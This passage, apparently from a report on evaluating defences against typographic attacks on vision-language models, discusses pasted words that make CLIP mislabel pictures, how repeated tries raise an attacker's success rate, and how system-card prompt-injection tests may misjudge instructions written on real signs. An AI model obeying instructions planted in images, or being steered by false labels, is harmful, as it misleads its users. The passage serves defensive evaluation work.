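The other main experiments did not adapt their attacks to the defence. Cheng and colleagues pasted in a word at a fixed size, colour and position. Waseda and colleagues made the training and test attacks with the same software, using one typeface and letters of 24 to 32 pixels. The tests of concept localisation covered a wider range of lettering, including signs painted into the scene, so they are better evidence that a defence works on unfamiliar text. However, they don't measure how well it works against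 an attacker who keeps trying.

Retries can undo much of a defence's benefit. On RTA-100, concept localisation reduced the average share of pictures that CLIP labelled with the written word from 38 per cent to 17 per cent. If an attacker tries five words on the same object, and each try succeeds independently at those rates, the chance that at least one works is 91 per cent without the defence and about 61 per cent with it. Real attempts on one object are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a fair evaluation should include the success rate after a stated number of tries as well as the average for one.

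The same details matter for the rates that developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A prompt-injection rate applies to signs only if the test put the instructions in images. Zhang and colleagues found that models favour typed instructions over those in images, so a test with typed instructions could greatly overstate the danger from a sign. A test with screenshots leaves out distance, angle and blur. A test made up only of instructions doesn't measure the effect of false labels or false statements, so a model could pass it and still identify an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.
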